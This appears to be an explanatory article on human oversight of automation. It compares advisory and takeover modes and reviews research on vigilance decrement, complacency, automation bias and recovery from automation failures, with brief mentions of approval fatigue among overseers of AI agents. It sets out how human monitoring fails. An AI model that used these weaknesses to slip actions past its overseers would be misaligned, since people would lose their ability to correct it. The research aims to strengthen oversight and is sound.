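# Advisory and takeover modes of human oversight, and how each affects the operator's vigilance

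## What is the difference between advising and taking over?

Human oversight of automation means keeping a person in a position to check, correct or stop a machine as it works. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room operators oversee the computers that run chemical plants, and drivers oversee cars that steer themselves. Programmers and office workers have recently begun to oversee AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Much regulation relies on such oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the European Union's AI Act treats it as a primary way of reducing risk, but they also warn that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

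Reliability depends partly on how designers divide the work between a person and a machine. The machine can advise and leave the action to the person, or it can act by itself while the person stands ready to take over. Both designs are decades old, and psychologists and engineers have long studied how each affects the operator's vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention during a task in which little happens.

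### The inaction test

The two modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. In advisory mode, the machine proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person acts on the proposal or consents to it. In takeover mode, the machine acts by default, and a person must step in to stop, correct or replace it. An operator who falls asleep therefore blocks all the machine's actions, good and bad, in advisory mode, but lets them all through in takeover mode.

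The test concerns only the machine's action. Advisory mode is not automatically the cautious choice, because an overheating reactor keeps overheating while a proposal awaits approval. The test also doesn't measure how capable the machine is. A household thermostat works in takeover mode because it acts without anyone's approval. A diagnostic program that outperforms every doctor in the hospital still works in advisory mode as long as a doctor must sign the prescription.

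The same equipment can work either way. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) discusses the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, whose operators can switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode when a ballistic missile approaches. In semi-automatic mode an operator must order a launch, while in automatic mode the computer engages the target and the operators monitor it. The report calls this switch "trading" control, a term from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. People and computers trade control when one hands a job to the other, and share it when they handle different parts of the job at the same time. Crews needed the automation because incoming missiles had become so fast, and it intercepted ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. But it also misclassified some of the objects it tracked, which led to what the report calls an unacceptable number of engagements of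 friendly forces.

### One fault, five arrangements

Within each mode, designers can leave more or less of the work to the person. A hypothetical fault in a chemical plant shows the main choices. A reactor holds a mixture that gives off heat, and a pump circulates cooling water through a jacket around it. The pump starts to fail, and the rising temperature sets off an alarm. The remedy is to start a standby pump and cut the feed of raw material. But a broken temperature sensor could set off a similar alarm, and cutting the feed would then ruin a good batch.

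The simplest arrangement is information only, in which the operator sees temperature and flow readings and perhaps hears an alarm. She must notice the change, work out its cause, pick a remedy and carry it out. She can make a mistake at any step, but the plant's computer has not led her towards a particular one.

With a recommendation, the screen also shows a diagnosis and a proposed remedy: the pump is failing, start the standby and cut the feed. She still has to operate the controls. The new risk is that she reads the message, doesn't check the water flow, and follows the advice when the sensor is at fault.

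Under approval, which engineers also call management by consent, the operator sees the same diagnosis and remedy, and the computer carries out the remedy if she presses a button. Checking the diagnosis now takes far more effort than accepting it, so she may press the button without reading. She may also be busy elsewhere and leave the request unanswered while the vessel heats up.

Under veto, or management by exception, the computer acts unless the operator objects. It announces that it will cut the feed in sixty seconds, and she has that long to read the announcement, judge it and object if she thinks it is wrong. If she stays silent, nobody can tell whether she checked and agreed or was out of the room. She can also veto a correct action and so keep the reactor hot.

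In the last arrangement, action with a human fallback, the computer starts the standby pump and cuts the feed on its own. The operator may see only a line in a log. Her job is to notice if the computer is handling the fault badly, or to respond to a takeover request, a signal that she must take control. She then has to work out the plant's state and steady it by hand. She can miss the problem, respond too late, or take control promptly and make the problem worse.

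Information, recommendation and approval belong to advisory mode because the feed keeps running until the operator acts. Veto and fallback belong to takeover mode.

### Levels, stages and the degree of automation

Researchers ranked such arrangements long before AI agents existed. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They were interested in supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a partly autonomous machine instead of steering it moment by moment. Their scale has ten levels. The table paraphrases a later version, reproduced in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), and matches it to the five arrangements.

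| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | Information only | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Recommendation | No action |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Recommendation | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommendation | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval | No action |
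| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Human fallback | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Human fallback | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Human fallback | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | No oversight | The action goes ahead |

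Advisory mode ends at level 5, and takeover mode begins at level 6. At both levels the computer diagnoses the fault, chooses a remedy and can carry it out, so an engineer could move a plant from one level to the other by changing a few lines of code. Moving to level 6 is a large change for the operator, because the computer then acts unless she objects instead of waiting for her approval.

Psychologists have also used shorter scales. Gawron describes a 1995 scale by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris with five steps: no automation; decision support; "consensual" artificial intelligence, which acts if the human concurs; "monitored" artificial intelligence, which acts unless the human vetoes it; and full automation. It differs from the five arrangements mainly at the ends. The lowest step has no machine help, and the highest leaves the human with nothing to do while the system runs.

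The ten levels describe only how a decision is made and executed, which leaves a gap. A bare thermometer and a computer that has correctly diagnosed a failing pump both sit at level 1 if neither proposes a remedy. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens closed the gap in 2000 by dividing the work itself into four stages, each of which a machine can do to a greater or lesser extent:

1. Acquiring information. Sensors sample the reactor's temperature and water flow, and the display may highlight the readings that have changed.
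2. Analysing it. Software combines the readings, infers that the pump is failing and estimates when the temperature will pass the safe limit.
3. Choosing an action. The computer picks the remedy, or offers several.
4. Carrying it out. Motors start the standby pump and close the feed valve.

A plant can automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. Its computer might do the whole diagnosis while the operator chooses and carries out the remedy, or the operator might type in her own diagnosis and let the computer respond to it.

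The term "degree of automation" combines stage and level into one ranking. A system has a higher degree if it does more of the work within a stage, extends to a later stage, or both. The ranking gives only an order, so it can't show that one plant is twice as automated as another. It also can't rank some pairs of systems, such as a computer that diagnoses faults completely but proposes nothing and one that diagnoses poorly but opens valves by itself. Where the ranking does apply, it is useful for prediction, because pooled experiments tend to show better routine performance and worse handling of failures as the degree rises.

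### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument against relying on a human fallback comes from process control. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered plants where computers manage normal running and an operator takes over in abnormal conditions. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and they leave operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are of two general kinds: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

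People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The controller may also hide the fault. In the reactor, it would open the water valve wider as the pump weakened, and the temperature would look normal until the valve could open no further.

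Even an attentive operator would face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" in monitoring the computer. A plant installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the owners installed it because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why hers should prevail.

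Taking over is hard for a different reason: the operator is out of practice. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced process operators changed a plant from one setting to another smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing around the target. Physical skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may take control like a beginner. He may then be unable to tell whether the swings on his screen come from the fault or from his own corrections. His knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people retrieve most easily what they use often. He also does not know how the process has been behaving. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act at once cannot do this. He needs more skill than usual, because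 something is probably wrong with the plant when he has to take over.

In her five-page paper, Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. Some of her evidence is anecdotal, such as the plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the plant should do so automatically. She thought human takeover was useless for failures that develop within seconds. Engineers must then provide a reliable automatic response, and if they can't and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her last irony is that the best automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest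 investment in operator training.

Bainbridge also had doubts about advice. Operators who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than those who have worked out what to do themselves, and their actions fit together less well. They also get no practice in thinking. She remarked that if operators only carry out orders, the computer could just as well drive a more reliable mechanism. She mentioned a study by Arye Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She therefore did not simply favor advisory mode over takeover mode, although she hoped that computers could support people who stayed in active control.

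### How each mode fails

Later researchers named the problems that Bainbridge described. The operator's feel for the process is now called situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues quote Endsley's definition, which has three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. In the plant, an operator can see that the water flow has dropped without understanding that the pump is failing or foreseeing that the vessel will pass its limit in, say, eight minutes.

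Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, so an operator who seldom checks a machine that almost never fails may be behaving sensibly. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

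Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, the operator cuts the feed because the machine advised it based on a broken sensor. It can also lead to an omission error, in which she misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, the pump fails, but the alarm doesn't sound and she doesn't check the gauge.

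In the narrower sense engineers use for control panels, a mode is a state in which the automation follows a particular set of rules, such as Patriot's semi-automatic or automatic setting. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which state the automation is in. Suppose the day shift switches the reactor's computer from approval to veto without telling anyone. The night operator sees a proposal she thinks is wrong and ignores it, believing it will lapse without her approval. A minute later, the computer closes the feed valve because she hasn't vetoed the proposal.

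The inaction test predicts which of these errors is more likely in each mode. In advisory mode, every action needs a person's approval, so the typical danger is careless consent, where she agrees to a bad proposal because agreeing is easy and the earlier proposals were fine. Mitchell and colleagues report this approval fatigue among users of AI agents, who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying attention to what they are approving. In takeover mode, a bad action needs nobody's approval, so the typical danger is that the person steps in late or never because she has lost track of the process or lost the skill to control it. The division is not strict, since an operator who relies on an alarm can commit an omission error in advisory mode, and one who obeys a false takeover request commits something very like a commission error. Unlike a missed intervention, careless consent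 leaves a record of approval. Anyone who later reads the plant's log will find that a person agreed to cut the feed, and may take this as proof that she checked.

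## Why does attention fade when a person only watches, and does doing the work prevent it?

Takeover mode works only if a person notices trouble in time. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching goes back to the Second World War, when British aircrew patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which showed up as blips on a radar screen. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council book about tank crews, the radar observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why.

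### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth simplified the observer's job to watching a pointer on a blank white face. It moved round in equal steps, one a second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants had to report these double jumps. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, there were 12 in every 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

In Mackworth's 1948 results, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. This happened even though the task was easy and participants had 36 signals an hour to keep them interested, far more than they would see on a submarine patrol.

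In Mackworth's variations on the experiment, an interruption could revive attention, but knowing in advance when it would matter most did not. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft seemed to enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

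Hundreds of later experiments have tested for the same decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a review in which performance usually stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a newer review that found deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes among soldiers, health workers, nuclear operators, air traffic controllers and lifeguards.

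The decline isn't universal, though. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note that the familiar curve describes a group average and often fits individuals badly. They also mention a study in which mammogram readers' ability to spot signs of cancer did not fall with time. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create the decline by forcing people to keep watch over something they don't care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of military surveillance and automated driving have found similar declines outside the laboratory.

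### Failing to see and declining to report

When a watcher's detection rate falls, she may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or more reluctant to report them. The detection rate alone can't separate these two causes, yet most vigilance research relies on it, as *Beyond detection rate* points out. Signal detection theory separates them by also counting how often people report a signal when there is none.

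Suppose the operator in the chemical plant watches the water flow reading for early signs of pump trouble. The reading fluctuates even when the pump is sound. A failing pump lowers it on average, but sound and failing pumps can give the same reading, so she needs a cut-off below which she will report trouble. If the pump is failing, she either reports it (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). If the pump is sound, she either reports trouble anyway (a false alarm) or doesn't (a correct rejection).

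Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between them. A positive c means that she demands more evidence than a neutral observer would. Both follow from her hit rate H and her false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. With invented figures, the same fall in hits can come from either cause:

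| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Later, if she has become reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Later, if she discriminates less well | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Reluctance can be reasonable. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives a formula for the best criterion, which she expresses as β, a close relative of c. It states how many times likelier the evidence must be with a signal than without one before the watcher should report it:

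β = [P(no signal) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If signals are rare, the first fraction is large and the watcher should wait for strong evidence. If a miss would be disastrous, the second fraction is small and she should report a signal even on weak evidence. Trainees usually practise on frequent signals, so part of the decline may come from learning that signals are rarer in the real task. Gawron also describes how this adjustment could go too far, with a strict watcher reporting few signals, concluding from those reports that signals are rarer than they are, and becoming even stricter.

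Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which cause matters more. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion rose during a watch while their sensitivity held steady, and Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that the answer depends on the task. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes one of his experiments, in which people listened to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with one they remembered. Hits and false alarms both fell in every group, which suggests growing reluctance to report a signal. But sensitivity (d′) fell only in the group that compared tones from memory at the faster rate.

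A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues then made loss of sensitivity look much more common, finding it in the vast majority of 138 conditions from 42 studies. Klein and Feltmate are not fully persuaded, because false alarms are so rare in many of these studies that sensitivity (d′) is hard to estimate. A person who looks away or daydreams for a few minutes also produces neither hits nor false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with poorer sensitivity. Some recent studies cited by Hemmerich and colleagues find that lapses and a stricter criterion predict the decrement more reliably than a loss of sensitivity.

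The dispute matters for oversight because the causes call for different remedies. Reducing the consequences of false alarms might help an operator who sees a doubtful reading and lets it pass, but it won't help one whose mind has wandered.

### Exhausted or bored?

One family of theories holds that watching uses up attention faster than the brain can replace it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that attention declines faster when the task is more demanding and when people are short of sleep. Watching is also hard work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people generally rate the mental workload of vigilance tasks above that of mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. In one experiment, a three-hour watch raised levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and in another, people's ratings of their fatigue more than doubled in 40 minutes.

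According to the rival theories, attention fades because the task is monotonous. With so little to do, people get bored and their minds wander. They report more mind-wandering as a session goes on, and they often perform better when the task is more varied or when they have a second task. This improvement is hard to explain with the depletion theory, because extra work should drain attention sooner.

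Experiments with complicated displays have produced conflicting results. When Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their participants still missed many signals.

Perhaps both theories are right at different levels of load. One experiment cited by Hemmerich and colleagues found a pronounced decline in attention when mental load was low or high and none when it was intermediate, but the result has not always replicated. The resource-control account assumes that people have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the start, but become less able to keep it on the task because the mind wanders by default. Hemmerich and colleagues say this account has some initial support but few thorough tests.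 Opportunity-cost theories add that people constantly and unconsciously weigh what they gain by continuing against what else they could be doing. An overseer whose machine hardly ever errs gains very little by watching it.

These theories differ on whether giving the watcher some of the work will help. It should help if she is bored, but it could make things worse if she is exhausted. Sharpe and colleagues don't choose between the theories, but they think the limits on attention may be biological, and that training and motivation cannot reliably overcome them. They call passive monitoring for rare failures perhaps the worst fit for human attention, and they expect operators to disengage further as AI becomes more reliable. They rely on vigilance research in general, since few experiments have studied people who supervise AI for long periods.

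### When the machine is watching too

Mackworth's participants were the only ones looking for the signal, whereas an overseer of automation usually watches something that a machine also monitors, and needs to act only when the machine misses a problem. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this situation in 1993, using a simple flight simulation and 40 non-pilots. In the main experiment, the participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants were supposed to notice and correct any that it missed.

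Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the automation always caught the same number, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (about 56 percent). For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants whose automation was constant detected about 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation varied detected about 82 percent. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When participants monitored the gauges without any automation, while still steering and managing the fuel, they detected more than 70 percent of the malfunctions.

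In a second experiment, participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the automation's misses, whether its reliability varied or not. This counts against explaining the main experiment's result as another vigilance decrement. The people in the main experiment apparently could have monitored the gauges, but they gave their attention to the two tasks that nobody else was doing, and a machine that always behaved the same way gave them little reason to look back. In a later review, Parasuraman and Manzey found such complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

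The automation in the 1993 study failed unrealistically often. Even the better version missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, and no airline would keep such a system in its cockpits. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this objection in 1996 with an experiment in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Among participants who also had to steer and manage fuel, only about half noticed the failure. They were less likely to notice it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, so time on watch did matter in this experiment. With one failure per session, we can learn little about any individual, and a good autopilot fails far less often than that. Still, the result suggests that the high failure rate in the earlier study was not what made people miss failures. If anything, frequent failures probably kept them more alert.

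Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, raised a different objection, which is that a missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency. Even an operator who checks the gauges as often as she should will miss some failures. The 1993 and 1996 experiments recorded what people detected but not how often they checked, so they show more clearly that oversight failed than that the operators used poor judgement.

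### Steering and watching

The first experiments on direct control used steering tasks. Around 1980, Kessel and Wickens had people use a control stick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watch an autopilot do it. At unpredictable moments the system began to respond differently to its controls, and participants had to report the change. The people who were steering noticed it faster than the people who were watching, with little loss of accuracy. In a follow-up experiment, people who had learned the system by controlling it were later better at monitoring it than people who had only monitored it.

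Ephrath, whose work on computer aid Bainbridge cited, reached the opposite result with Laurence Young. In their simulated instrument landings, pilots detected failures better when the autopilot was flying than when they were flying themselves. The most likely reason is workload. Following a cursor takes little attention, but flying an instrument approach by hand takes so much that the pilots had little left for noticing faults. The faults were also different. A person holding the stick can feel a system begin to respond oddly, but can't feel a fault that shows up mainly on the instruments.

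Endsley and Kiris asked in 1995 whether the same thing happens with decisions. Their participants solved navigation problems with an expert system set to one of the steps on their five-step automation scale, and then the system failed. People who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions on their own than people who had worked manually, and the intermediate steps did less harm. The fully automated group could still report the basic facts on the screen, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore blamed passive thinking, in which people look at information without working on it, rather than a lapse of vigilance.

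### Air traffic controllers

The most realistic comparisons come from air traffic control. In the 1990s, American planners proposed Free Flight, a system in which pilots would choose their own routes and eventually keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers, who had always directed the traffic, would mostly monitor it.

The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know how reduced involvement in directing traffic would affect air traffic controllers. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, put 16 working controllers through four half-hour simulations. The controllers directed traffic as usual in two of them and watched a recording of traffic that someone else had directed in the other two. Aircraft arrived about once every two minutes in the quiet simulations and once a minute in the busy ones. From time to time,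 an experimenter telephoned the controller with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher. The radar display stayed on, so the time taken to answer showed how quickly the controller could find or work out the information.

Controllers who were watching busy traffic took about twice as long to answer questions about the current situation as they did in any of the other three simulations. They weren't short of time, since they picked up the ringing phone sooner than when they were directing equally busy traffic, and they rated their workload as lower. After the simulations, they also matched fewer aircraft labels to the right positions from memory when they had only watched. Yet in questionnaires they rated their awareness as highly as when they had been in control, and an overseer who doesn't know she has lost track has no reason to ask for help or look harder.

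Willems and Truitt found no difference on questions about what the aircraft would do next. They also measured only awareness, since the controllers had no failure to catch. In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested detection by having 18 controllers work in simulated traffic, sometimes keeping the aircraft apart themselves and sometimes monitoring while the pilots did so. The controllers were worse at detecting potential conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close) when they were only monitoring, and also when traffic was heavy. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that controllers keep authority over separation.

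*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, reports a 2015 NASA simulation that tested automating only part of the controller's job. Eight retired controllers always had to resolve conflicts by giving the aircraft new instructions. In one condition they also had to find the conflicts by scanning the radar, as controllers normally do. In the other, a computer found them. To keep the controllers from searching, the computer hid all the traffic until it predicted a conflict, then showed the whole picture with the two aircraft highlighted.

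Controllers who found the conflicts themselves issued an instruction within 30 seconds in 59 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent when the computer found them. In denser traffic the gap was slightly wider, at 64 to 51 percent. A controller who has been following the traffic seems to have already done some of the thinking by the time she spots a conflict. But the measure is rough, because controllers had to press a key when they noticed a conflict, and if they pressed it late, their response looked faster than it was. Also, when the hidden traffic reappeared, its labels sometimes overlapped, and the controllers may have had to sort them out first.

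The advantage also did not last. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues looked only at the hour-long runs, leaving out the 20-minute ones, and the shares were nearly equal at 53 and 51 percent. Controllers who searched for conflicts themselves took an average of 68 seconds to resolve one, compared with 45 seconds for those who left the search to the computer, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Mercer and colleagues suggest that an hour of searching by hand had tired the controllers.

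Speed may be the wrong measure, however. Screen recordings showed that controllers who had found a conflict themselves sometimes waited on purpose so that their instruction would fit a larger plan for the sector. Controllers who were handed a conflict tended to fix it at once, often with a cruder change such as a new altitude. Those without the search task also took about a second longer to answer questions about the traffic, though they got as many right.

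Both NASA conditions are advisory under the inaction test, because no aircraft changed course until a controller gave an instruction. The controllers still seem to have understood the traffic less well when they stopped searching. Requiring a person to take the final action doesn't guarantee that they have followed what led up to it.

### Why acting helps, and when it costs too much

People who control a system expect a certain response to each input, so a different response is evidence of a fault. A spectator would have to detect the same fault by eye. In Kessel and Wickens's work, the benefit of steering carried over to watching, which suggests that controlling a system also builds a lasting sense of how it should behave.

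Acting also improves memory. Willems and Truitt cite laboratory studies in which people remembered what they had produced or done themselves better than what someone else had done for them. Planning may also help memory. They suggest that the controllers who only watched had less motive to work out how the traffic should flow, since the pilots would follow their plan only by luck.

But they also cite a series of studies in which controllers worked without flight progress strips, the paper slips used to track each aircraft. These controllers did their mental work as well as before or better, apparently because they had less to do. Writing on strips may not be the kind of activity that keeps a controller aware of the traffic. Together with Ephrath and Young's landings and NASA's hour-long runs, these studies suggest that a task helps if it makes the operator think about what the machine is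 doing, but that the benefit disappears if the task takes up the attention she needs to notice trouble.

Approving a computer's decision is partly acting and partly watching. An operator who works out that a pump is failing and starts the standby herself will look to see whether the flow recovers. If she only presses a button to accept the computer's diagnosis, she has made no plan of her own and may remember little of what she agreed to. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) comes close to testing whether that one decision is enough to keep an operator involved. In the study, 12 pilots steered a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges while a computer found targets and selected weapons. In one condition, the pilot checked the computer's choice and fired. In the other, the computer fired as well.

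The pilots responded to abnormal gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they kept the decision to fire and in 3.81 seconds when they did not, but they steered more accurately when the computer did everything. Handing over the decision did not stop them from noticing mistakes. The computer selected the wrong weapon once in each automated trial, and in the fully automatic condition all but one of the pilots correctly reported how many targets the computer had destroyed. However, Hancock had told them beforehand that he would ask, and each trial lasted only six minutes.

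## Does more automation make failures harder to handle, and does this hold for expert control-room operators?

Hancock's pilots handed over only one decision, and the effects were small. Designers often automate several functions at once, so they need to know whether the harm grows as they automate more. Christopher Wickens, who had worked with Kessel on the steering experiments, predicted that it does. He called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and lighten the operator's workload while the machine works, but performance should suffer more when the machine fails, because the operator has lost situation awareness.

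Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a computer that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. With a more automated version, surgeons should work faster and more accurately when the computer is right, but their performance should also suffer more when it fails.

Even if the prediction is correct, high automation may be a good bargain. Suppose that moving the chemical plant to a higher degree brings a gain B in each batch where the computer works and an extra loss C in each batch where it fails, which happens with probability p. On average the move pays if

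(1 − p)B > pC

If one batch in 1,000 fails, more automation is a mistake only if the extra loss from a failure is more than 999 times the gain from each successful batch. A spoiled batch probably wouldn't cause that large a loss, but an explosion could. Better software makes failures rarer, but it may also increase the extra loss from each one, because operators check a very reliable machine less and get less practice.

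### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the prediction by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rank orders instead. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and treated two results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings:

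τ = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

N is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D is the number in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. Tau is +1 if the result rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people recover from a breakdown significantly worse at the highest degree but equally well at the other two. Then N is 3, C is 0, D is 2 and the results contain one tie, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

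| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Rose with automation | No clear trend | Fell with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The improvement in routine work is the most consistent result. The averages for return-to-manual performance and situation awareness are significantly below zero, though the result for situation awareness is only barely significant (p = 0.049). The average for workload is just short of significance.

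These figures measure how consistently results changed with automation, but not by how much. If an experiment has only two conditions, a single significant difference gives a tau of 1 or −1 however small it is, while a large difference that misses significance counts as zero. A plant manager therefore can't use a tau of −0.34 to work out how many more minutes a crew would need to bring a highly automated reactor under control.

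The return-to-manual measure is also limited to complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the whole task by hand. In the reactor example, the computer would shut down and the operator would have to manage the cooling herself, without first having to discover that the computer had mistaken a broken sensor for a failing pump. Onnasch and her colleagues did use data on such hidden errors, but they grouped commission and omission errors with test and questionnaire scores as measures of situation awareness. The figure of −0.34 therefore concerns how well people do once they know they must take over, and a person in takeover mode may fail before she realizes that she must.

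### The line between diagnosis and advice

Onnasch and her colleagues then looked for the stage of automation at which the harm begins. They selected six experiments that compared machines that only gathered or analysed information with machines that also chose or carried out actions. In this group the correlation for return-to-manual performance reached −0.90. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to a breakdown once a machine takes over choosing what to do. Like Willems and Truitt, they attributed this to people remembering better what they have produced themselves. They also rejected the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, since each increase seemed to bring both benefits and drawbacks. They advised keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery by hand is a serious concern.

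However, the −0.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure return-to-manual performance. The two taus were −0.816 and −1. Both experiments came from Manzey's group in Berlin, which had people run a simulated life-support system, and Onnasch worked on both. Without them, the average shrinks from −0.34 to about −0.17 across the other seven experiments. The Berlin results may well be right, but other laboratories would have to find the same drop with other tasks to establish a general boundary.

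If the boundary is real, advisory displays fall on both sides of it. A display that only shows a diagnosis of pump failure is on the safer side. If it adds "start the standby pump and cut the feed", it is on the riskier side, because the computer has chosen the remedy. To stay ready for a breakdown, the operator would therefore have to work out what to do herself, as well as take the final action.

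In an older experiment, the harm came from automating a different step. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber divided a fast-changing control task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people shared these steps with a computer in different ways, and the automation failed several times. Automating implementation helped most while everything worked, but people who had no part in implementation recovered worse from failures. Automating selection reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options together, the results were worse than when either did it alone.

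Endsley and Kaber's participants thus seem to have lost more by no longer carrying out actions than by no longer choosing them. In the chemical plant, the danger would then begin within advisory mode, when the operator only approves actions and no longer works the controls herself. The experiment's overall tau for return-to-manual performance was almost exactly zero, even though some arrangements did harm recovery. A single ranking from less to more automation can miss such harm, because it matters which jobs the person gives up as well as how many.

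### A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator

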